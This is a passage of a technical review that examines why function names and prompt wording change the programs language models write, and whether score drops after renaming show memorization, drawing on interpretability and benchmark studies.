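Comparing prompts with the resulting programs shows that a word can change the outcome, but not how. Narula and colleagues suggest that a cue may call up solutions from its domain, a stated priority may bias later choices, or a writing style may call up the algorithms that usually accompany it. They leave causal tests to future work, and their comparison of meaning with typography can't distinguish the first two explanations. Other accounts are more specific, and some researchers have looked inside models for evidence.

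### Names as statistical evidence

The simplest account is that a model uses every part of the prompt as evidence about what comes next. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposes that language models in general learn during training that documents have hidden themes. One such theme is the biography, in which a name tends to be followed by a nationality and then an occupation. Given a prompt, the model infers the theme and continues in the same way. For a coding prompt, the theme could be the algorithm.

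Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. If only two algorithms, A and B, are possible, the odds between them are

P(A | name, description) / P(B | name, description) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(name | A) / P(name | B)] × [P(description | A) / P(description | B)]

The first ratio on the right compares how common the two algorithms are overall. The other ratios compare how often the name and the description occur with each algorithm.

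In the median prompt, A sorts the list first and B takes the middle position directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two are equally common, that the name `median` favours A by 50 to 1, and that the description favours B by 10 to 1. The odds are then 1 × 50 × 1/10, or 5 to 1 for A, a probability of 83 per cent. With a neutral name such as `pick`, the name's ratio becomes 1, and the same description makes the odds 10 to 1 for B.

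This multiplication assumes that the name and the description are independent once we know the algorithm. For example, among programs that sort first, those called `median` would need to have the same mix of descriptions as the rest. Real code violates this assumption because programmers write both the name and the description to describe the same thing, so multiplying the two ratios counts the shared information twice. The exact formula replaces the last ratio with P(description | A, name) / P(description | B, name), so changing the name can also change how much the description counts.

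On this account, a name should matter most when the description is weak. That fits the large drop in Codex's performance when Mouselinos and colleagues removed both the name and the keywords. The account fits the `product_plus_2` test less well, because a model choosing between two programs would always write one of them, and many of Codex's programs matched neither the name nor the description.

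Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested whether influences on a model add up this way. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 sample answers in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured the probability that it would answer the next yes-or-no question in character. They also steered the model by adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to its internal state as it ran. In their equation, the sample answers supply evidence and steering shifts the prior odds. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between the equation's predictions and the model's actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas.

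In a sum of this kind, a small term reverses the choice only when the log odds are near zero. That would explain why one word usually has no effect but sometimes changes the whole program.

However, in the fitted equation each further sample answer adds less to the log odds than the one before, whereas independent pieces of evidence would each add the same amount. The experiment also involved no code. To test the account on names, someone could train a small model on programs with known counts of each name and algorithm, then check whether its likelihoods follow the formula.

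Narula and colleagues recorded some token probabilities for the Fibonacci task. They ran GPT-4o five times each with the professor persona, a junior developer persona and no persona. With the professor, words linked to matrix exponentiation, such as "matrix" and "exponent", reached peak probabilities between 76 and 99.9 per cent. The peak was at most 7.6 per cent without a persona and 1.2 per cent with the junior developer. The classifier still labelled all 15 programs as the ordinary method that keeps only the last two numbers.

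A token with a probability of 99.9 per cent is the model's top choice, not a signal below it as Narula and colleagues describe, and the model would almost certainly have written it. GPT-4o may have mentioned matrix exponentiation in a comment and then written a loop, or the classifier may have mislabelled the programs. In either case, the probability of the word "matrix" doesn't measure how likely the model was to use the algorithm.

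### Where the model's attention goes

Attention moves information between tokens. A model processes its prompt in a few dozen successive layers. In each layer, units called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens and draw information from each in proportion to its weight. One natural hypothesis is that a name misleads the model when attention heads give it too much weight.

Akli and colleagues measured the last layer's attention weights at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, and averaged them over all heads. On HumanEval, 60 to 86 per cent of the attention went to the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30 to 50 per cent went to the input and output format and the worked examples. They infer that models rely on these parts when the wording elsewhere is vague.

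Attention weights can't establish that. A long region collects more attention than a short one even when the weights are spread evenly, and the paper doesn't compare the attention shares with the length of each region. Earlier layers have also moved information between tokens, so a token in the description may carry information from the function name. And a weight measures how much a head draws from a token, which may not affect the output.

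The renaming results show that part of a prompt can influence a model more than its share of attention suggests. On HumanEval, the signature and the examples together received at most 40 per cent of the attention, but new function names lowered scores almost as much as new descriptions did. Akli and colleagues measured attention only on the original prompts, so we don't know whether "currency" received more of it than "resource" did. Researchers could test for a causal effect by blocking attention to the suspect word and checking whether the program changes.

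### Circuits that copy and circuits that trigger

Some researchers look for circuits, small groups of components inside a model that together do a recognisable job. One well-known component is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

Copying of this kind could explain the results of another experiment by Jones and Steinhardt. Each prompt began with a faulty function, made of the first lines of the correct solution followed by an irrelevant loop that prints the inputs. The real task came next, with the same correct first lines already filled in. Codex wrote the start of the irrelevant loop in 32 to 61 per cent of its solutions, and changing the faulty function's name made almost no difference to how often this happened. An induction head would repeat the loop because it had followed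 the same lines earlier in the prompt, but Jones and Steinhardt did not look inside Codex.

Function vectors are a closer match than induction heads, which can't explain why `median` leads to sorting, since nothing in that prompt sorts a list. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes function vectors as triggers for specific procedures in a language model. If a researcher takes such a vector from a prompt that demonstrates a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and inserts it into a prompt without demonstrations, the model tends to perform the task. A name might trigger "sort, then take the middle" in a similar way. If so, copying the model's internal state at the name into another prompt should make the model use the same algorithm there, but nobody seems to have published that experiment.

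### Patching a misleading word

Activation patching tests how a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and token, affect its answer. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and token replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", replacing that activation was enough to cause the shift.

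Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, patched models as they read code with misleading names and comments. They wrote three versions of each of 45 short Python functions. In one case, the first version's wording and code both concern even numbers. The second version changes "even" to "odd" in the wording, and the third keeps the original wording but changes the code. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted the output.

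The conflicts lowered accuracy by 39.7 points on average, and up to 49 per cent of a model's answers matched the misleading wording. Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only conflicts that misled at least one of the four models, so we can infer little about ordinary code from these figures.

The patching results use a recovery score. Let *m* be the model's preference for one candidate answer over the other, measured as the difference between their raw scores. Then

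recovery = (*m*ₚₐₜ𝒸ₕₑ𝒹 − *m*ₒₗ𝒹) / (*m*ₛₒᵤᵣ𝒸ₑ − *m*ₒₗ𝒹)

where "old" is the prompt receiving the activation and "source" is the prompt supplying it. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that the model's preference became the same as on the source prompt. The table gives medians for the most effective layer at each place. One of the models has 28 layers and the others have 32.

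| Where the patch went | Most effective layer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Other tokens with a clear effect | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | 23–26 | 1.00 |

Abdelsalam and colleagues see three stages here, in which information enters at the changed word, passes through a few tokens and collects at the last position, where the model writes its answer. But patching would give much the same results in the first and last stages for almost any pair of prompts. In the earliest layers, the prompts differ only at the changed word, so patching there amounts to swapping the word. In the final layers, the model computes its next token from the last position alone, so patching there copies the answer from one prompt to the other.

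The middle row is more informative. Typically only one intermediate token passed the cut-off of 0.3. Because of that cut-off, the median of 0.52 leaves out weaker effects. In the example with even numbers, the token was the 0 in the code's test for evenness. The misleading word had apparently changed how the model represented the code itself, well before it chose an answer.

The study locates an effect but doesn't identify the attention heads or other components that produce it. Its models read finished functions or wrote tests for them, and never had to choose an algorithm. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examines the limits of patching one site at a time and offers a checklist for reporting such evidence. For the median prompt, one could patch the activation at `median` into a run with `pick` and compare the scores of `sorted` and `values` after `return`. If the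 patch made the model prefer `sorted`, we would know that the name's activation can cause the error.

### Is there a switch between recall and reasoning?

Recall might also be a general state of the model that a familiar word switches on. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, report something like this in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took questions that call for reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, and questions that call for memory, such as the capital of a country. For each group they averaged the activations at the last token of the question, and then subtracted one average from the other:

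*r* = mean(reasoning questions) − mean(memory questions)

The result is a direction in activation space that separates the two kinds of question. Adding a positive multiple of *r* to the activations pushes the model towards reasoning, and adding a negative multiple pushes it towards memory. After Hong and colleagues tuned the size of the push on separate questions, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 24.2 to 33.5 per cent on the reasoning questions in a collection of exam questions, and from 49.0 to 53.1 per cent on school mathematics. Mistral 7B's score on a multilingual mathematics test stayed at 12.0 per cent.

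In Hong and colleagues' most relevant result, pushing the models towards memory hurt their performance more on school mathematics problems with new numbers than on the published versions. We would expect this if the models had stored some of the published problems, as the researchers suspect.

Another of their tests is much weaker because it used only questions the model had answered wrongly, so accuracy could not fall. They chose 184 such questions for which Llama 3 8B's activations were on the unexpected side, and pushed the activations towards the other side. Accuracy rose from 0 to 21 per cent.

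It is also unclear what the direction represents. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found a direction in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that perfectly separated 200 reasoning questions from 200 factual ones. But a classifier that used only the questions' vocabulary did almost as well, ranking a random reasoning question above a random factual one 99.1 per cent of the time. The direction may therefore partly reflect differences in vocabulary between mathematics problems and trivia.

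Nabi then compared the model with a version trained further on mathematics. The direction in the further-trained model still separated the groups, but it was about 63 degrees from the original direction (cosine 0.453). Even if a direction marks recall in a model, it may not do so after more training.

Better scores after steering don't prove a change from recall to reasoning either. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applied the method to questions about idioms, and steering towards memory often helped slightly more than steering towards reasoning. The study reports the best layer for each combination of language, task and type of steering. Choosing the best of many layers can make steering in both directions appear to help.

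Hong and colleagues found that HumanEval and MBPP coding problems lie near the boundary between memory questions and reasoning questions, and they take this to mean that coding needs both recall and reasoning. They did not steer a model while it wrote code. Nobody seems to have checked whether a name like `median` moves a prompt towards the memory side, or whether steering the model towards reasoning would make it follow the description.

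### Commitment in the first tokens

A cue may need to affect only the few tokens where the candidate programs differ. In the median program, the name no longer needs to affect the output once the model has written `return sorted`.

Greedy decoding can even produce the less likely algorithm in this way. Suppose the model gives the sorting program a total probability of 40 per cent, always in the form `return sorted(...)`. The other 60 per cent is split evenly between correct programs that start with `return values` and correct programs that first store the position in a variable called `middle`. The first token is then `return`, with a probability of 70 per cent. Of those 70 percentage points, 40 belong to `sorted` and 30 to `values`, so the model writes the sorting program. A new name in the prompt could lead the model to write a correct program by shifting enough of the correct method's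 probability to one of its two openings, without changing the total probability of either algorithm.

If the model commits to a solution early, renaming should also affect parts of the program unrelated to the name. In the seven repairs that Akli and colleagues attribute to new function names, the model rewrote the whole program and happened to fix an unrelated error.

The second task in Abdelsalam and colleagues' study provides some causal evidence. They had the models write unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input, and then patched the tokens the model had written just before the expected value. Some of these patches changed which value the model was more likely to write, with a median recovery of 0.54 for tokens above the cut-off. The conflict was therefore reaching the expected value through text the model had already written.

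A program with an unhelpful opening can still be correct. In Jones and Steinhardt's test with the irrelevant loop, between 3 and 11 per cent of all Codex's outputs contained the start of that loop and were correct.

The model may also choose an algorithm before it writes the first token. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models which reason step by step set the amount of reasoning in their activations as soon as they have read the question. That finding concerns the length of the answer, and we don't yet know whether models settle on an algorithm equally early. One test would keep the name `median` but start the program with `return values[`. If the model then finished correctly, the name would mainly influence how the model begins the program. The reverse test would use the name `pick` and start the program with `return sorted(`.

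### Does renaming stop recall or redirect it?

Akli and colleagues say both that vaguer wording forces the model to reason and that a general term such as "network" activates a better-fitting template. Either effect could turn a failing answer into a passing one, but in the second case the model is still recalling a solution.

The odds formula favours the second account because it has no separate state for reasoning. With a neutral name, the result depends on the other evidence. The description's 10 to 1 in favour of B may itself come from similar descriptions in the training data. When renaming repairs a program, the model may simply have recalled B instead of A.

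An experimenter could tell the accounts apart by varying the wording and the requirements separately. For example, a task might ask for the shortest route through a network whose roads are all the same length. Breadth-first search is correct here, because the route with the fewest roads is also the shortest. The experimenter could then make the lengths differ but keep the word "network". If the model still writes breadth-first search, the unchanged wording may have led it to recall the same template. If it switches to a method that uses the lengths, its program is following the requirements, but it may well have recalled that method too, so a requirement with no standard solution would be a harder test.

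The choice of replacement word should also matter. If vague wording makes the model reason, "network", "map" and "system" should produce programs that use the same method. If each word calls up its own template, the methods should differ from word to word, and some should be wrong. The 35 programs that vaguer wording broke in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B may already contain templates that don't fit the problem.

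The evidence on writing code leans towards redirection. The repairs that Akli and colleagues credit to general terms mostly led to standard templates. In the Fibonacci task, even meaningless random identifiers made models more likely to write the conventional program.

Misleading names may do less harm when a model reads code than when it writes it. In Le and colleagues' test, they made GPT-4o repeat far fewer published outputs but hardly lowered its accuracy. A finished program contains everything needed to compute its output, so a model that can't recall a stored answer can still follow the code line by line. When the model has yet to write the program, it has no code to follow and may instead use whichever other learned solution is easiest to recall.

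## Does a change in score after renaming prove that the model was remembering?

A change in score after renaming does not by itself prove that a model was remembering. Researchers often give every identifier in a benchmark a new name and read a lower score as a sign that the model had memorised the original tasks. That reading depends on three premises:

1. The renamed task is as hard as the original.
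2. The grader ignores names.
3. More results change than chance would produce.

Memory is the natural explanation for the change only if all three premises hold. They also matter when a score goes up, as in the repairs that Akli and colleagues attribute to vaguer wording.

### Is the renamed task as hard as the original?

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* notes that meaningful identifiers reduce the mental effort of human readers and poor ones increase it. Renaming variables can therefore slow down a reader who has never seen the program before and has no memory of it. Shen and colleagues accordingly warn that a model's sensitivity to names doesn't identify an internal mechanism.

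Mathematical proofs allow a fairly clean test, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof regardless of the names in it. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) used the Natural Number Game, a series of 68 theorems that builds arithmetic from basic axioms. Li replaced the names of all definitions, axioms and theorems with strings that ranged from slightly garbled to completely random. The prompt supplied the renamed definitions and the earlier theorems, so the models had everything they needed to write the proofs.

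All five models took significantly longer on the renamed game, but only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also proved significantly fewer theorems. Li takes the lost accuracy as a sign that these two had relied on familiar names. The extra time suggests a simpler explanation, that the renamed game is harder for every model and some can make up for it with more work. (Random strings probably also take more tokens to read and write, which would add time without any extra reasoning.)

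Partly garbled names sometimes lowered scores more than completely random ones. If renaming lowered scores only by disrupting the models' recall, partly garbled names should lower them less, because they still resemble the originals. Li suggests that the remnants of familiar names distract the models.

### Does the grader ignore names?

Much of a drop in score after renaming can come from the grader. The clearest evidence comes from *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), which studied specifications in TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system may behave over time and find design errors before they build it. A TLA+ specification lists a system's variables, its starting states and the steps that can change them. A program called TLC explores every state that a small version of the system can reach and checks the required properties.

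The study used 111 tasks from the TLA+-Bench collection. In each task, the model writes a specification from an English description. To grade it, TLC reads a configuration file that lists the properties to check by name. The specification fails unless it defines every listed property under exactly the same name.

One task describes a barrier, a point where each of several processes waits until all the others have arrived. The configuration file lists `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty` for TLC to check, but neither name appears in the description. A model might guess `TypeOK`, which many TLA+ authors use, or it might remember both names from the published file. After renaming, the file lists `Octvcq` and `Bvwcdylhaazalut`, which no model could guess or remember. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote five specifications for the renamed task, and all of them failed even though they described the barrier correctly.

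In 78 of the 111 tasks, the description leaves out at least one required name. Opus's score on these tasks fell from 11.3 per cent to zero. On the 33 tasks that state every name, it fell from 68.5 to 61.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second drop, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from −2.4 to 18.2 points, so the true drop may be zero.

Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same specifications by behaviour. Their grader tries to match each specification's variables to those of the human-written reference. It then checks that the reference allows everything the model's specification allows, and the reverse. Without the reverse check, a system that never moves could pass, because it never does anything forbidden. The grader accepted all 90 renamed references it could handle and rejected all 105 references the researchers had deliberately altered.

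| Model and type of grade | Tasks | Original | Renamed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, by name | 111 | 28.3% | 18.2% | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, by name | 90 | 31.8% | 21.3% | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, by behaviour | 90 | 38.4% | 35.3% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5, by name | 111 | 9.2% | 7.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5, by behaviour | 90 | 10.9% | 10.9% | 0.0 |

When the same 90 tasks are graded by behaviour instead of by name, Opus's drop shrinks from 10.4 to 3.1 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 7.3. The behaviour-based grade also has faults, such as rejecting a specification that uses TRUE and FALSE where the reference uses 1 and 0. If every specification that passed only the name-based grade also counted as correct, the drop would be 5.1 points. Grading by name therefore accounts for between half and 70 per cent of Opus's original drop.

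Some of that share may still involve memory, because a model that has seen the published file may know the hidden names. Something similar happens in Python. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 bug-fixing problems from this benchmark, all of which an earlier model had often failed. In 35.5 per cent of them, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation` that isn't named in the problem description, so many correct fixes fail.

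Another problem's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled while working on this problem that the project had added the parameter around the version it uses. Renaming `edit_only` would remove that advantage, and the resulting drop in score would show that the model had remembered the parameter's name, but not that it had remembered how to fix the bug.

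Hidden names are less of a worry in HumanEval, where the prompt states the function's name. But Akli and colleagues left the tests unchanged when they renamed functions, and don't explain how the tests call the renamed functions. A mismatch would probably make a program crash. Claude Sonnet 4's programs ran almost as often with the vaguer prompts as with the originals (97.6 per cent against 98.2 per cent), so mismatches can't explain much of its 7.3-point loss from new function names.

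### How much do new names cost when the task is unfamiliar?

The training data of Opus and GPT-5 are secret, so Bisharat and colleagues first looked for indirect signs of memory. They showed Opus the first 40 per cent of each published file and asked it to continue. For 46 of the 111 files, it reproduced at least 50 tokens in a row. But TLA+ files share a lot of standard text, so it did the same for 25 of the renamed copies, which exist nowhere online. Tasks with a long match lost 8.7 points after renaming, while the others lost 11.1. If Opus had been relying on memory, the first group should have lost more, though the difference could easily be chance.

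In their main experiment, they split the 111 test tasks into random halves and trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on each half, so every test task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. Both copies also trained on 292 other tasks, and each went through its training tasks three times.

Let *c* be a copy's pass rate on the original version of a task and *r* its pass rate on the renamed version. The subscript 1 marks the copy that trained on the task, and 0 marks the copy that did not. The difference in differences, averaged over *n* tasks, is

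DiD = (1/*n*) Σ [(*c*₁ − *r*₁) − (*c*₀ − *r*₀)]

The first bracket is the drop in score on a familiar task, which can include both lost recall and the difficulty of working with new names. The second is the drop on an unfamiliar task, which should include only the difficulty. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the part of the drop that depends on having seen the task.

Under the behaviour-based grade, training on a task raised Qwen's pass rate by 7.6 points with the original names and by 4.2 with the new ones. The difference in differences is the gap between these gains, which is 3.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures. Renaming lowered the pass rate on unfamiliar tasks by 4.9 points, so the total drop on familiar tasks was about 8.2 points. A researcher who saw only the total might attribute all of it to memory, although 4.9 points of the drop would probably have occurred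 without it.

Renaming lowered the pass rate of a second model, Gemma 4 31B, from 22.0 to 17.1 per cent on familiar tasks and from 14.0 to 12.7 per cent on unfamiliar ones, so the same calculation gives a difference in differences of 4.9 − 1.3 = 3.6 points. New names seem to have hurt Gemma less than Qwen, but the interval for Gemma's 1.3-point drop on unfamiliar tasks runs from −2.0 to 4.9.

The pass rates are at best suggestive evidence of memory. The interval for the difference in differences runs from −0.2 to 7.3 points for Qwen and from −0.9 to 8.2 for Gemma, so both include zero. The two estimates are close, but they aren't independent, because they come from the same tasks split the same way.

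The probabilities that the models assigned to the reference specifications show memory much more clearly. Bisharat and colleagues calculated the average log probability that a model assigned to the tokens of each reference. Training on a task raised Qwen's average by 0.34 with the original names but only 0.18 with the new ones, so renaming removed about half of the gain. Assuming natural logarithms, these gains make each token about 40 per cent and 20 per cent more likely on average, respectively. Renaming reduced the gain on all 110 tasks measured.

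Part of this loss is expected, since a model can't have learned random names it never saw. But renaming also reduced the gain on the other tokens, such as keywords and operators, from 0.31 to about 0.24, even though these tokens were the same in both versions. The old names had been making the rest of the remembered text more likely, which is direct evidence that a name can help a model recall more than the name itself.

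These results also show that a renaming test can fail to detect memory. More than half of Qwen's gain in pass rate from training remained after the renaming, so a model could remember a task and still lose little of its score when the names change. Most ordinary words in the descriptions stayed the same, including "barrier" and "process", so the study can't show the effect of replacing a domain noun. The descriptions also kept the names of well-known algorithms such as Paxos, and Opus's loss on those tasks did not differ significantly from its loss on the others.

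Memory could account for some of the 4.9-point drop on unfamiliar tasks, although Bisharat and colleagues write that it plays no part. The specifications come from public repositories, and Qwen may have seen some of them before the experiment began. The effect of memory is probably small, because models of this kind pass at most 1 per cent of such tasks without extra training. The difference in differences is more reliable, since both copies began with the same earlier training.

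The copies' training was also unusual because it paired each specification with the exact description used in the test, whereas public specifications normally appear in training data as files on their own. Copies trained on the files alone showed no clear gain in pass rate.

### What did the renaming remove?

Another assumption is that the renaming changed what the experimenter meant to change. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, describes how this assumption can fail. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into readable code, but the original names are lost, so it supplies labels such as `param_1`. Claude Sonnet 5 replaced these labels with descriptive names, and Asjad measured how similar the new names were to those in the original source.

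The aim was to find out whether the model had worked out the names by following values through the code. Consistent renaming can't test this because it preserves every reference. It might turn `total = total + x` into `x = x + total`, which does the same thing with the names swapped. Scrambling picks a new name at each occurrence, so the line might become `x = total + total`, and a reader can no longer tell which value goes where. Asjad at first used consistent renaming by mistake, and a full draft of the paper presented the result as the effect of destroying the references. Asjad's count of the surviving references revealed the mistake. All of them had survived consistent renaming, while only 28 per cent survived scrambling, about as many as would survive by chance.

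Across all 25 textbook functions, consistent renaming and scrambling both had almost exactly zero effect on the model's naming gain. Their effects had seemed to differ in a first sample of five functions, but that difference was probably chance. In that sample, consistent renaming lowered the gain by 0.060, on a scale where the useful range is about 0.17 to 0.20, and the interval excluded zero. Scrambling lowered it by only 0.028, even though it destroys more information, and the interval included zero.

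Asjad treats a gain that survives scrambling as a possible sign of memory, whereas in a renaming test the sign is a loss. Such a gain doesn't prove memory either, because scrambled code still contains its loops, arithmetic and constants. For example, a model can choose the name `count` because the code keeps adding 1 to a variable. The model also recovered names better than chance for 20 functions it can't have memorised, because Asjad wrote them for the study and kept them unpublished.

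### Does renaming hurt most on well-known tasks?

A drop in score that appears only on tasks the model has probably seen would be better evidence of memory. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, looked for this pattern when models repaired Java bugs. They replaced names with synonyms and rewrote parts of the code without changing what it did, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Each model had ten attempts at each version of each bug.

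On Defects4J, an old and widely copied collection of bugs, all seven models did worse on the altered code, by 4.0 to 16.0 points. On GitBug-Java, which contains bugs from 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.3 points, GPT-4o gained 1.8 and GPT-4o mini lost 8.7, and none of these changes was statistically significant. This is roughly what we would expect if the models were remembering the older bugs. But GitBug-Java supplied only 37, 17 and 15 usable bugs for the three models. The models may also have seen these bugs, which date from January to October 2023, because the paper puts the models' training cutoffs in October and November of that year.

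The way De Koning and colleagues chose the bugs could have produced part of the drop. For each model, they kept only the bugs it had fixed at least once in their original form. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of fixing each of a set of bugs on any attempt. In ten attempts, it will fix about 65 per cent of them at least once, and its average success rate on those bugs in those attempts will be about 15 per cent. If the researchers test the same bugs again without changing anything, the rate will return to about 10 per cent, a drop of 5 points. This effect matters most for weak models such as StarCoder2, which fell from 13.9 to 6.1 per cent, and much less for Claude, which started at 77 per cent.

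De Koning and colleagues also compared the drops in score with how familiar the code was to four open models, which they estimated from the probability each model assigned to the original file. Among the more familiar half of the bugs, scores dropped more on more familiar code, but the correlations were only 0.17 to 0.40. For three of the models, the drops grew again on the least familiar code. A high probability can also mean that the code is conventional, and a model may score higher on conventional code to begin with, so its score has further to fall.

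The study gives little evidence that names cause the drops. Renaming alone had a clear effect only on Gemma 2. For Claude and GPT-4o, the most harmful change was replacing a chain of `else if` conditions with nested ones. Renaming was linked to a drop in these two models only when combined with that change, although the paper's conclusion says that renaming significantly hurt Claude.

### Could the flips be chance?

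A model can go from failing a problem to solving it by chance, so Akli and colleagues counted the LiveCodeBench problems that at least two models solved only after the same change to the prompt. Vaguer wording had this effect on 69 problems, and deleting a constraint had it on 27.

How many such problems would chance produce? The estimate that follows is this reference's own calculation. Suppose each model's repairs fall at random on the 1,055 problems, independently of the other models' repairs. If model *i* has *f*ᵢ repairs, it repairs any given problem with probability *p*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ / 1,055. With vaguer wording, this ranges from 1.7 per cent for CodeLlama 7B to 5.9 per cent for GPT-5 mini. The probabilities that no model and exactly one model repairs the problem are

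P(0) = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*₁₀) = 0.672

P(1) = P(0) × Σ *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ) = 0.273

That leaves 0.055 for two or more models, or about 58 of the 1,055 problems. The table compares the calculated results with the published counts. "Clean" problems are those that at least two models newly passed and no model newly failed.

| Problems repaired in | Vaguer wording: chance | Observed | Constraint deleted: chance | Observed |
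|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more models | 58 | 69 | 31 | 27 |
| Two or more models, "clean" | 42 | 33 | 23 | 14 |
| Three or more models | 6 | 15 | 2 | 3 |

We would therefore expect most of the 69 problems even if the repairs were unrelated. For deleted constraints, the count is slightly below chance.

Akli and colleagues treat the clean problems, those with several repairs and no breakages, as evidence that the original prompts contain something harmful. But picking such problems after seeing the results will produce a group that appears to benefit, even in random data. Someone who tossed ten coins many times and kept only the rounds with no tails could wrongly conclude in the same way that the coins favour heads.

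The same selection affects the reported ratio of repairs to breakages. On the 69 problems, vaguer wording produced 154 repairs and 50 breakages, about three to one. Random problems chosen for having at least two repairs would give a higher ratio, about 6.4 to one, because they would have only about 19 breakages. The real problems broke in other models much more often than that, which suggests that many of them switch easily between passing and failing under any rewording.

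The excess at three or more models is less likely to be chance. Independent repairs would produce about 6 such problems, and would produce the observed 15 well under 1 per cent of the time. The repairs are therefore not independent, but this doesn't show that a misleading word connects them. Some problems are far too easy or too hard to flip, which concentrates the repairs on the rest. If only half of the problems could flip, random repairs would give about 95 problems in two or more models and 19 in three or more, both above the observed counts. Related models, such as the two Qwen models, may also respond similarly to the same changes, and some of the new prompts may be clearer than the originals.

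The prompts with typing errors and untidy formatting are a better baseline because they kept the original terms. Based on the published totals, these prompts repaired about 296 programs, compared with 411 for vaguer wording. If any disturbance would repair about 296 programs, only about 115 of the 411 repairs need a further explanation. This estimate is rough, because a misspelling can also weaken a cue and vaguer wording usually changes more of the text.

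### A design that would isolate memory

An experiment could isolate memory by combining controlled training with the old-output test, which changes a task and counts how often a model still gives the old answer. The researchers would write new pairs of tasks that no model could have seen. Both tasks in a pair would have the same function name and similar wording but need different methods. For example, a function named `median` might have to return the median in one task and the item in the middle position in the other.

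One copy of a model would train on the first task from a random half of the pairs, and another copy on the first task from the other half. Both copies would then attempt the second task from every pair, with the original name and with several replacements. The researchers would count the programs that give the old answer and calculate

memory effect = (old answers with original name − old answers with new name), task seen − the same difference, task not seen

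If new names make a task harder in general, both copies should make more errors, and the subtraction removes most of that effect. It also removes the influence of what both copies learned earlier, such as a general habit of sorting whenever a function is called `median`, because that habit would appear in the second difference. The experiment could therefore distinguish memory of a particular task from recall of a solution template, which a renaming test alone can't do.

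The prompts would have to state every name that the tests require. The researchers would also need to run each original prompt many times and test harmless edits that leave the names alone, to measure how often results change by chance. They should check that each renaming keeps every reference intact, and choose the problems for analysis before seeing the results.

Detecting a memory effect of a few points would take a fairly large study. Judging by the spread in Bisharat and colleagues' results for Qwen, about 240 tasks would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3.3 points. Their source has only 146 suitable TLA+ specifications, but short Python tasks are much easier to write. It would be harder to control what models such as Opus and GPT-5 are trained on, because only the companies that train them could do that.

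## Which rewordings help, and which do harm?

A rewording helps when it removes a misleading cue and keeps everything else the model needs, but most rewordings change several things at once. In the invented median prompt, renaming the function to `pick` removes the hint that the model should sort. A random string also removes that hint, but gives the model a long, meaningless name. Calling the function `largest` would replace one false hint with another.

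Someone who only wants a working program needs to know how many programs start working after the rewording and how many stop working, not whether the model remembered a particular task.

### Letters, random strings and shuffled names

Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of renamings in *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*. They gave Codex introductory exercises from Aizu Online Judge, a website that runs submitted programs on hidden inputs, and changed the variable names in the descriptions. In one version, they replaced each name with a random 32-character string. In another, they shuffled the existing names, so that `H` might stand for the width and `W` for the height. In the third, they used `a`, `b`, `c` and so on. Codex wrote 20 programs for each exercise.

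| New variable names | Exercises | Correct, original | Correct, renamed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 10 | 54.9% | 34.0% | 38% |
| Shuffled names | 9 | 52.0% | 32.8% | 37% |
| `a`, `b`, `c` | 10 | 54.6% | 42.0% | 23% |

All three drops were statistically significant, and they can't result from grading by name, because the website checks only what a program prints. Shuffled names did about as much harm as random strings, probably for a different reason. Shuffled names are short and familiar, but they describe the wrong quantity.

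Random strings are hard for models to handle even when there is no algorithm to choose. In a separate test, Shirafuji and colleagues replaced the text that a program had to print. When they changed "Hello World" to a random string in one exercise, Codex's success rate fell from 93 to 70 per cent. Some of the generated programs treated such strings as encoded text and tried to compute them.

Codex used the variable names from the description in 73 per cent of its programs when those names were the originals, but in only 10 per cent when they were random strings. Using different names isn't an error, since a program can call its variables anything. The drop also doesn't show that Codex recognised the exercises, because the study did not measure how often Codex used the original names when given random strings.

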